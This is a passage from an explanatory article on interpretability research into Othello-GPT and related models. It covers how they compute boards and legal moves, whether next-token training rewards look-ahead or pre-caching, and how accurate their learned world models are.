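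### From a list of moves to a board

A person with a list of Othello moves would replay them in order, turning over discs after each one. Othello-GPT cannot do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to compute one step after another.

Access to earlier positions doesn't solve the problem, as a commenter explained under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Jennifer Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues. Suppose the network finishes computing each board at its sixth layer. At the next move, the attention heads can read that finished board only from the seventh layer on, but the network should have finished the new board by then. So any board information it reads from earlier positions in time to use must be only partly computed.

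Working out which squares are empty is the easy part of the computation, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the earlier moves into the current position in the move sequence, in a direction almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty". A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 percent accuracy before those heads act and 98.9 percent immediately afterwards. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to play and others only to the opponent's, so these heads switch between odd and even positions at each turn.

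Ownership is harder to compute, since one move can turn over discs in several directions. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move turned over. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network tended to predict moves for a board on which that disc had not been turned over. The edit reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions depend on this information too, although editing ownership directly worked better.

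Jennifer Lin and colleagues traced one rule the network uses to assign ownership of squares. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning owned by the opponent of the player about to move. That opponent has just played A4 and may have captured discs along this line. Attention heads carry forward whether B4 was played earlier in the game, and if it was not, another neuron blocks the rule.

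This rule is not correct Othello, because it leaves out who owned B4 and C4 and whether the line ends in a disc that allows a capture. It therefore sometimes marks squares incorrectly, and in those cases the network takes more layers to identify the correct owner. Throughout the first five layers, the internal label of a square often becomes stronger and then weaker again, as it would if many unreliable rules were adding and subtracting evidence. The label mostly settles around the sixth layer.

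The researchers therefore proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. They presented this as their best guess in an interim report and did not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure. Their evidence for the board computation is one fully traced rule and the general pattern across layers, which is much narrower than their evidence for the next stage.

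### From the board to legal moves

After C5 C6 D6, White may play C4 because C4 is empty, C5 is "yours" and C6 is "mine". Jennifer Lin and colleagues call such a combination a board pattern. They count 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal in Othello, 15 to 18 for each square. A network could predict legal moves by checking all of them and raising the probability of a square whenever one of its patterns is present.

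Many neurons in the second half of the network appear to detect board patterns that make a particular move legal. The researchers compared each neuron's activity with the patterns on the board, across 60,000 boards. They scored the match with F1, which reaches 1 only if the neuron is active whenever one of its patterns is present and at no other time. 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2 percent of all patterns, and 90.6 percent with the threshold lowered to 0.9.

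In the fourth to seventh layers, switching off these neurons lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of only 1.5 percent and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, it raised the move's probability by 15 percent, so the neurons there normally lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suspect that this comes from the training data, random games in which every legal move is equally likely. A network that had simply added up reasons for each move would need to even out the results.

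Some other neurons respond mostly to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. The move number helps predict legal moves because corners are never legal in the first few moves but often are later. This is a heuristic, since it doesn't use the state of the board.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, here on the board, that ends in a predicted activation. The tests could use the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it turned over, and each prediction could use at most four tests. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules or none at all.

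The researchers then replaced neurons with their trees, and the network's predictions stayed accurate. The predictions should have suffered if the trees captured only when the neurons were active, but not what mattered about their activation. When the researchers instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance dropped sharply, most of all in the sixth and seventh layers.

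A more precise test used two patterns that make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. Singh and colleagues zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one of the patterns, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given share of its original value.

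| Fall in the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons they switched off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of the original, all 60 squares | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Below 1%, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Below 1%, 48 squares outside the central 4×4 | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons are clearly selective, by a factor of about four over the whole board and about ten away from the centre. But in most cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the researchers switched off every neuron they could link to the pattern. Some of the remaining probability may come from a third line that also made the move legal, since the experiment excluded only one alternative. Singh and colleagues take the incomplete effect as a sign that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves.

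Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of these. For each position, they noted the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first layer at which the network's predictions, read out at that layer, were all legal. Early in a game, the probes usually get the board right at an earlier layer than the predictions become legal. From about move 30, this order is sometimes reversed, and the reversal becomes more common towards the end of the game. It still occurs when the probes need to be right only about the squares that make each move legal.

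One likely reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. But the network still uses the board at that stage, since edits to the board after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. It may make a rough prediction with shortcuts, then use the board to correct it in later layers.

### Are the heuristics an algorithm?

Another commenter on the bag-of-heuristics post argued that its conclusion depends on what an algorithm looks like when its steps run in parallel. A simple program for finding legal moves would apply the same local check to every square in every direction. An ordinary computer would run these checks one after another, in an order that reveals the program's structure. On a parallel machine that order disappears, and the same program would look like many unrelated rules. The commenter suggested that if a short description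 can generate all the rules, the network may contain one algorithm after all.

The evidence on this differs between the two stages. The pattern neurons look a good deal like such a program, since together they cover most of the patterns that a complete one would check. The rule for A4 does not look like part of one, because it is sometimes wrong and, as Jennifer Lin and colleagues found, does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. They also suggest that unreliable rules could explain why the network still makes illegal moves, though they did not examine its errors to check.

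The network may have learned this solution because of its size. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), and Jennifer Lin and colleagues suspect that this is far more than the task needs. A smaller network might not have room for so many separate rules and might have to learn a more general method. But the commenter who explained why the network cannot replay the game doubted that a more general method would take any less computation. A rule that applied anywhere on the board would still have to run separately for each square within the same forward pass.

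### What does this say about future moves?

These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the present board and uses that representation to choose its output. The researchers read and edited only facts about discs already on the board. Van Duijn and colleagues present Othello-GPT as their leading example of an internal world model, but they take their evidence for planning from a commercial language model.

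The mechanism also gives some reason to doubt that the network looks ahead. The traced rule for ownership starts from a move in the game record, and attention heads supply the earlier moves. To work out the board after an unplayed move, the network would need to apply similar rules to a move that exists only in its activations. The network has mostly computed the present board by around the sixth layer, which leaves two layers for anything further. Look-ahead is still possible, since a partly computed board might be enough, but none of the rules traced so far performs it.

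The network might still prepare for later moves by pre-caching. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a model whose training did not reward pre-caching had a much weaker internal representation of the board.

The network trained on human games is a better place to look for strategy. Li and colleagues compared it with the network trained on random games by editing one square at a time and recording how much the probability of the top move fell. The squares that mattered to the network trained on random games were almost always those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered to the one trained on human games. They take this as a sign that the latter learned to make strategically good moves. That seems reasonable, but such strategy need not involve look-ahead. A player can prefer squares near an edge, or avoid those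 next to an open corner, without considering the opponent's replies.

A later experiment seems more relevant to the question because it tested two moves instead of one. Researchers retrained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Li's two sets of games and measured how often they produced illegal moves. These are the error rates after full training.

| Training games | One move | Two moves |
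|---|---|---|
| Random | Under 0.1% | 2.8 to 6.2% |
| Human | 3.3 to 13.7% | 21.9 to 37.2% |

Even a perfect score in the second column would not show that a model thinks two moves ahead. Language models normally generate text one token at a time, so the model writes the first move and then produces the second in a new forward pass, with the first move in its input. It could therefore choose the first move without any information about the second.

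Ordinary generation does not easily account for the size of the drop, though. After a legal first move the record is still legal, and the model is almost always right on legal records. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per move, only about 0.2 percent of pairs should contain an illegal move, and the lowest reported rate is 14 times that. Something other than accumulated ordinary errors must have made the two-move task harder. If a model had to produce both moves from a single forward pass, for example, it would need some representation of the board after its own first move, so success would be evidence that it represents a future state.

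Producing a legal move followed by a legal reply would not be evidence of planning. Most legal moves in Othello leave the opponent with a legal reply, so a model can choose the first move without considering the second. The players in the random games also chose moves without regard to what came next. A test of planning needs positions in which the right first move depends on a particular continuation.

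## When does next-move prediction reward looking ahead?

Testing for planning and training a model to plan both require positions in which the right move depends on what comes later. Next-token prediction rewards working out future moves only if doing so helps to predict the next token or makes a later prediction easier. Whether it helps with the next token depends on how people or programs produced the records, which differs greatly between Othello games, chess games and maze solutions.

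### Two penalties of the same size

In the random Othello games, every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction gives each of the $M$ legal moves a probability of $1/M$. After C5 C6 D6, White has two legal replies, and the best possible network gives each a probability of one half. Its penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when the penalty is calculated with the natural logarithm), whichever reply follows. Working out which reply is more likely to win would not reduce this penalty.

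Suppose the path through a maze reaches a fork with two openings. A network that cannot tell which one leads to the goal gives each a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69 nats. A network can bring this loss close to zero by tracing the branches before it predicts, because the recorded path always takes the opening that leads to the goal and the input lists every connection needed to find it.

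A network could achieve part of that reduction in the penalty without tracing a whole branch, by preferring the opening that points towards the goal or rejecting a branch that ends after one cell. Training rewards tracing a whole branch only for reducing the penalty that remains after such shortcuts. Even with that reward, training may not find the method. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Bachmann and Nagarajan that next-token training can silently fail on planning tasks in which one step is hard and the rest are easy.

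### What a missed sacrifice costs

Human chess games fall between these cases. Players choose some moves by calculating several moves ahead and others from habit, and the game record does not show which moves were calculated. The following example uses invented numbers to estimate how much worse a predictor would do if it could not look ahead.

Suppose that players find a certain sacrifice 60 percent of the time, while the predictor gives it a probability of only 5 percent because it cannot see why the sacrifice works. Treat all the other moves as a single outcome, which players choose 40 percent of the time and the predictor expects 95 percent of the time. Compared with a perfect predictor, its average extra penalty in this position is

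$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.05} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.95} \approx 1.14 \text{ nats}.$$

This extra penalty is larger than the loss from guessing at a maze fork, but if only one position in 200 is like this, it averages about 0.006 nats per move. A network that put 1 percent of its probability on illegal moves in every position would lose $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.010 nats per move. Eliminating those illegal moves would reduce its loss nearly twice as much as learning to predict every such sacrifice. If one step in ten of a maze solution is a two-way fork, guessing at forks adds about 0.07 nats per step, roughly twelve times the average penalty for missing the sacrifices.

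Chess records do reward look-ahead, but perhaps only weakly, and a network can improve its predictions in many other ways. A network with little capacity or a short training run might never learn to look ahead. The reward could be larger than in this example, because players calculate before many moves that are not sacrifices. But a network can probably predict most of those moves fairly well by recognising familiar patterns.

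### Does search help to predict people?

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured something close to this reward in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They used Monte Carlo tree search to adjust the predictions of the Maia networks, each of which had learned to predict the moves of Lichess players in one narrow range of ratings. One setting controls how far the search may depart from the network's own probabilities. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly, with the best setting they tried for each rating.

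| Players' rating | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |

The gain is small but grows with the players' strength, as expected if stronger players calculate more. But more search sometimes reduced accuracy, which fell to 47.4 percent for players rated 1100 when Jacob and colleagues gave the search the most freedom. To predict a person's move, a network has to look about as far ahead as that person did and reproduce the person's oversights.

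Later networks gained little from search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a transformer trained on sequences of moves from human games. Adding search raised its accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which reached 57.1 percent on the same test positions without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. The positions come from blitz games, in which players have little time to calculate.

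These results may mean that few human moves depend on calculation, at least in fast games, or that the networks already do some of the calculation internally, leaving less for an external search to add. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. It is also a coarse measure, because it does not change when the probability of a sacrifice rises from 5 to 40 percent if another move still ranks first. Jacob and colleagues found that search, after a correction to its output, also reduced the cross-entropy with human moves, which is the quantity that training reduces.

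### How a later penalty changes earlier computation

So far, the only penalty in question has been the one for the next token. But a game-record transformer also learns from its penalties at later tokens, because later positions in the sequence read what the network computed at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects by treating each position as if it had its own copy of the weights. If $\theta_i$ is the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the average penalty at position $j$, the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is

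$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ train the computation at each position to predict the next token. The terms with $j > i$ train it to improve later predictions. In the record C5 C6 D6, for instance, the error in predicting D6 can change what the network computes at C5, even though the next token there is C6.

The terms with $j > i$ reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues contrast pre-caching with breadcrumbs, a rival account in which the features that best predict the next token happen to be the ones needed at later positions as well. A researcher could then find information about later tokens in the residual stream even though no penalty at a later position had shaped it.

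To distinguish the two accounts, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which removes the terms with $j > i$. The forward pass stays the same, so later positions can still read everything in the earlier streams. But errors at later positions no longer change how the network computes those streams. The weights $\tilde\theta$ of a fully myopic model satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

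which means that no other weights would predict the next token better at the current position while all earlier positions went on using $\tilde\theta$. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one the myopia gap. A small gap means that a model can predict almost as well without pre-caching.

### A task that needs pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which a small network would do badly without pre-caching. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is on with probability $p$. Its target is

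$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n .$$

If the switch is off, the network only has to repeat the current number. If it is on, the network has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is not useful at position $n$, but any of the next ten positions may need it. A two-layer network can compute this sine in its first layer when the number arrives, then add up ten of them in its second layer. If it does not compute the sines in advance, it has to compute a function of ten numbers in a single layer.

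The networks with ordinary training learned to prepare the sines in advance. When the switch was on 30 percent of the time, their error was 0.0030, compared with 1.03 for myopic networks and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. When the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, the error was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training. (These figures are adjusted for how often the switch is on.) At the 1 percent rate, about 90 percent of the sines are never needed, because the switch stays off at all of the next ten positions. The network evidently learned to prepare information it would usually not use.

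Linear probes supported this explanation. After the first layer, they could recover the sine of the current number only. After the second, they could also recover the sines of earlier numbers. The probes could not have computed the sines from the numbers alone, since $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

Multiplication is a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, with each number written last digit first. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99 percent of the time and the myopic model 26 percent.

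They then trained models on numbers of at most five digits, padding every number with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros add no information but give the network more positions at which to compute. Ordinary models did better with the longer padding, but the myopic models' accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent. Myopic training does not reward using the padding for intermediate results, and the longer input probably makes it harder for attention to find the digits that matter.

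### How much pre-caching does ordinary text reward?

The myopia gap was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million short sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore achieved about 94 percent of the reduction in loss that context gave the ordinary model, without any training signal to prepare information for later.

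This favours breadcrumbs as the main explanation in a model of that size, though some pre-caching may also occur. At the start of a text, the myopic GPT-2 predicted better than the ordinary one because it could use all its computation for the next token. It soon fell behind as the text grew longer, because more of the earlier positions contained nothing prepared for later tokens.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much this preparation worsens prediction of the next token. They froze the ordinary model, used it to supply the streams at earlier positions, and trained a second network only to predict the next token from them. The second network reached a loss of 3.26, which is 0.02 below the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens only slightly worsens GPT-2's prediction of the next one.

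The gap grew with model size across the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the myopic versions had to adjust to losing any pre-caching they had learned. The gap may have grown simply because the larger models had more to relearn. Throughout the original training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the part of the gradient that improves each position's own prediction was larger than the part that helps later positions.

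Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token competes with carrying information for later positions by giving each job its own stream. They inserted an extra token after each text token and had the network make its prediction there. Later positions could read the extra token only within a window of 64 tokens, so long-range information had to come from the original token's stream. At five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this design had a lower loss than a standard transformer. The difference was 0.042 for the smallest model and 0.068 for the largest.

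Only part of that improvement comes from separating the two jobs. Monea and colleagues also trained a model with the same extra computation but one stream for both jobs, and it achieved much of the gain. Separation reduced the loss by a further 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. This is about as large as the increase in loss that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, although the data and methods differ. The reduction from separation did not grow with size, so the widening advantage over standard transformers seems to come mainly from the extra computation.

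### Where does a feature get its training signal?

The myopia gap describes a whole model, but it does not explain why a particular feature exists. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn study this by following the gradient through a single residual stream. They choose a position $i$ and a layer $k$, then compute each penalty $L_j$ twice, once normally and once with a block that stops the gradient from passing through that stream. The block leaves the value of the penalty alone and changes only its gradient. With $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ for the blocked version, the full gradient has three parts:

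$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}} \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right) \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j} \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct part of the gradient reaches the chosen stream from the next-token prediction, and the pre-cached part reaches it from later predictions. The shared part never passes through that stream. The three parts add up to the ordinary gradient because the blocked terms cancel.

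A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature before that feature is useful. Suppose an Othello network learns to identify the owner of a disc because a legal move depends on it at move 30. The network may also identify the owner at move 20, even if no legal move depends on the disc yet. Training can produce this feature, which looks like preparation for later moves, without any gradient from later losses passing through the residual stream at move 20.

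The pre-cached part can do something the others cannot, as a small task shows. The network sees ten random tokens, then has to continue with whichever token most often followed "A" among them. A natural two-step solution is to mark each token that follows "A" and later count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens, so the network can learn to make it only from the loss on later tokens. Ordinary two-layer models got the first answer right about 99 percent of the time and myopic ones 76 percent. When the answer was just the most common token, myopic models did almost as well as ordinary ones, because a single attention step is enough.

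### Discs that do not affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues applied the same analysis to a six-layer transformer trained on random Othello games. They counted a disc as useful at a given move if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. After C5 C6 D6, all seven discs on the board are useful, but later in a game some discs affect no legal move. Tracking those discs does not help the network predict the next move. Linear probes still recovered them better than chance, though less well than the useful ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

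The researchers trained the model twice to find out where these representations came from. After the first run, they fitted a probe for each square. They then repeated the run with the same starting weights and order of games, and measured at each step how far each part of the gradient moved each probe's reading towards its final value. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals. A positive value means the corresponding part of the gradient helped build the representation.

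| Part of the gradient | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For discs that do not affect the next move, the direct signal is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two are positive and the shared signal is probably the larger. So the network seems to track these discs partly because they will affect later moves, but mostly because it uses the same weights at positions where they already affect the next move. The estimates come from one training run, cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and vary a good deal over a game.

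The myopic Othello model with the weaker internal board, mentioned earlier, comes from the same work by Rofin and colleagues. It also trained less stably and never predicted legal moves as well as the ordinary version. The pre-cached signal in the table is small, but a small signal can still be necessary, as in the task with the marks for "A". To use boards from earlier positions in time, Othello-GPT's attention heads must read them when they are only partly computed, and myopic training does not reward the network for making those partial boards useful to later positions.

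None of this requires the network to predict a future move, because the information it stores for later is about discs already on the board.

### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison with four-layer language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. The average loss was 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, so the ordinary models gave the correct token about twice as much probability, as a geometric average. For Wu's GPT-2, ordinary training raised this probability by only about 13 percent.

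Pre-caching did not seem to matter for grammar. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, and the direct signal to these features was much stronger than the pre-cached one. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story, to which the pre-cached signal contributed more than the direct one in the middle layers. The models received only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer this position from the content.

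The large gap is hard to reconcile with the Pythia results, in which smaller models had smaller gaps. One reason may be that the two groups defined myopic training differently. Attention reads an earlier stream through keys and values, which the network computes from that stream with learned weights. Wu and colleagues let the training signal from later penalties update those weights and blocked it only at the earlier stream itself. Rofin and colleagues blocked it before it reached the weights, which removes more of the training signal. The data and the length of training also differed, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

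### Why pre-caching is not look-ahead

A network can pre-cache without looking ahead, because pre-caching concerns *when* the network uses a result, while look-ahead concerns what the result is about. In the task with the sines, for example, the network stores a fact about a number it has already received. It could not predict the later numbers, which are random and independent.

A model can also look ahead without pre-caching. The way Leela and Maia-3 are trained rules out pre-caching. Maia-3 receives the current board and several earlier ones and predicts a single human move, so if it looks ahead, it must have learned to do so because calculation helps predict that move.

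In a maze, a network could trace the route to the goal before its first step and keep the rest of the route for later steps. The penalty for a wrong choice at the first fork would train it to trace the route, and the later penalties would train it to keep the result. Myopic training would remove only the incentive to keep the result. A myopic model that still chose correctly at the first fork could therefore be looking ahead, and a large myopia gap would not by itself show that the ordinary model looks ahead.

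This distinction affects how to read an experiment on Gemma 2, a language model from Google with 2 billion parameters in the version studied. Retraining it was too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues estimated the role of each feature from the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations into many features, and switched off one feature at a time. For each feature they calculated

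$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in predictions at later tokens}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}} .$$

A high $Q$ suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low $Q$ suggests that it is direct. The features with the highest $Q$ mostly concerned code, such as class and method definitions, where an early token can constrain many lines of later text.

Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict later tokens from the activations at the current token, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the map used. At every distance they tested, features with a high $Q$ aligned less closely, meaning that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than direct features did. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

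The result supports breadcrumbs over pre-caching as an explanation of why a probe can read later tokens from Gemma's activations. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that the model doesn't plan. Rofin and colleagues use "look-ahead" for any ability to predict later tokens from the present activations. In the stricter sense that Jenner and colleagues tested in Leela, the network must also use a future move to choose the present one. A feature that does this would be direct. If a language model chose the knight sacrifice because one of its features represented the rook's later move to h4, switching off that feature would strongly change the next prediction, so the feature would have a low $Q$. The same feature would also help a linear map predict the rook move. Look-ahead in the stricter sense could therefore produce the same pattern as breadcrumbs.

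Other methods have found signs of short-range planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), for example, reports a case where the computation before the output mainly concerns the next few tokens. For Gemma, a more decisive test would change a feature that represents a particular later token and check whether the model then outputs a different *next* token that suits the new continuation. The test would also need texts in which the next token depends on that continuation. If such positions are as rare as the sacrifices in the chess example, an average over ordinary text could easily miss them.

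## Are the learned boards accurate enough to simulate moves?

The most direct way for a network to look ahead is to apply a possible move to its internal board, work out the resulting board, and repeat. This simulation needs a correct starting board and a correct rule for updating it. Predicting the next token requires less accuracy, because a wrong disc often makes no difference to the next move. In a simulation, the error stays on the board and can spread to other squares with each move.

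### How small errors add up

A compact probe in *From States to Dynamics* classified 99.2 percent of squares correctly from Othello-GPT's activations. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the share of boards without a single error would be

$$0.992^{64} \approx 0.60.$$

So a probe that is almost always right about a single square could still get at least one square wrong on 40 percent of boards. Suppose a network started with boards this accurate and updated them correctly on 95 percent of moves (an invented figure). After three simulated moves, it would have the right board in $0.60 \times 0.95^3$, or about 51 percent, of cases.

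This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A network that misses a captured line gets several discs wrong at once, which concentrates the errors on fewer boards. If errors always came in groups of three, about 84 percent of boards would have none. The probe may also misread a board that the network represents correctly.

When a network follows a recorded game, it can work out the board from the full list of moves at every turn, so a mistake at one move need not carry over to the next, but a simulated move would not be in that list.

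Small error rates add up over a game, even when the model has the full list of moves in its input. *From States to Dynamics* generated 1,000 games by sampling from Othello-GPT's own probabilities, and 115 of them contained at least one illegal move. That corresponds to about one illegal move in 475.

### Two routes to one board

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks by the moves they allow, without reading a board from their activations. They treated a game as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finitely many states in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. In Othello, the state is the board and whose turn it is, and each token is a move.

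A network has completely recovered the automaton if, after every possible record, it gives more than negligible probability to all the legal moves and to no others. Getting the next move right most of the time is much easier. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of states, because it makes mistakes only once a column is full.

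They therefore compared whole continuations. Two records can contain the same moves in a different order and still lead to the same Othello board with the same player to move, so the same continuations are legal after both. To test whether a network treats such records as equivalent, they sampled 30 continuations after one record, using only moves to which the network gave a probability above 1 percent. They then checked whether every move also stayed above 1 percent after the other record. If any move failed, the pair scored zero.

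The second test uses two records that lead to different boards. These boards may allow the same next moves, with their legal moves differing only several moves later, so the researchers looked for the shortest continuations that are legal from one board but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that actually distinguish the boards. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the network gets right.

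Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, with these results.

| Training games | Same board: precision | Different boards: precision | Different boards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games is close to perfect. The score of zero for the network trained on championship games is harder to interpret. Championship players avoid many legal moves, so a good predictor of their play gives those moves probabilities near or below 1 percent. A small shift across the 1 percent threshold counts as a failure even if the network represents the move as legal.

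A further test avoids this problem because it depends only on legality. The researchers let each network generate games, but at every move they had a fixed probability of replacing its choice with another legal move. Without replacements, both networks produced legal games. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of moves at random, only 66 percent of the championship network's games stayed legal. When they replaced 10 percent, only 5 percent of its games did. The network trained on random games kept at least 96 percent of its games legal in every condition, even when the researchers replaced half the moves with the legal moves it had rated least probable.

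At a detour rate of 1 percent, about 45 percent of 60-move games contain at least one detour. Since 34 percent of all games failed, roughly three out of four games with a detour went wrong. The championship network apparently tracks the game well only while the moves resemble those in its training data. It was also trained on far fewer games, so the style of play may not be the only cause.

Vafa and colleagues tested transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. A network trained on random walks through the streets passed the same-state test every time when they compared only the next turn, but only half the time when they compared longer continuations. A network can therefore pass the test perfectly one step ahead and still have a state that is unreliable for simulation.

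In all of these tests, the network receives the moves as ordinary input, one at a time. The network trained on random games evidently keeps track of moves it receives, but it might not be able to follow the same moves within one forward pass.

### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. They call their method an inductive bias probe, but it measures behaviour after retraining rather than reading a fact from the activations. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, retrained the network on 100 labelled records, and recorded how it then labelled other records. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

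If the network generalises from the board, two records that lead to the same board should get the same label, whichever labels it learned from. Records that lead to different boards should get unrelated labels. With $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that the network gives record $x$ after retraining on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the board, the two measures are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{R-IB} &= \Pr\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \\
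\text{D-IB} &= 1 - \Pr\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats inputs with different states differently. On both, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A 12-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello games gave the highest probability to a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. Four other kinds of sequence model scored 0.56 to 0.68 on R-IB and 0.61 to 0.80 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models do not use the board as the basis for learning new tasks.

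A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same retraining, which complicates this conclusion. A network with random weights has learned nothing about Othello, so it must be possible to do fairly well on this test without a board. The test records are also very similar. They are the beginnings of 210 ten-move openings that all lead to one board, chosen so that a network could not pass just by recognising the same moves in a different order. The results are weak evidence about the middle of a game, where most captures happen.

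The scores also depend on how many labelled records the network learns from, so no single score describes how much it relies on the board. With ten records instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

The transformer was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves, and this pattern seems more informative than the number of errors. Vafa and colleagues found that its D-IB score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves and 0.63 for pairs that allow different ones. The other four models showed the same pattern. The researchers also retrained Mamba models, which process sequences without attention, to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

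This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that a network represents discs less well when they do not affect the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves one turn later, so a network that represents them identically can predict the next move perfectly and still fail on the second step of a simulation.

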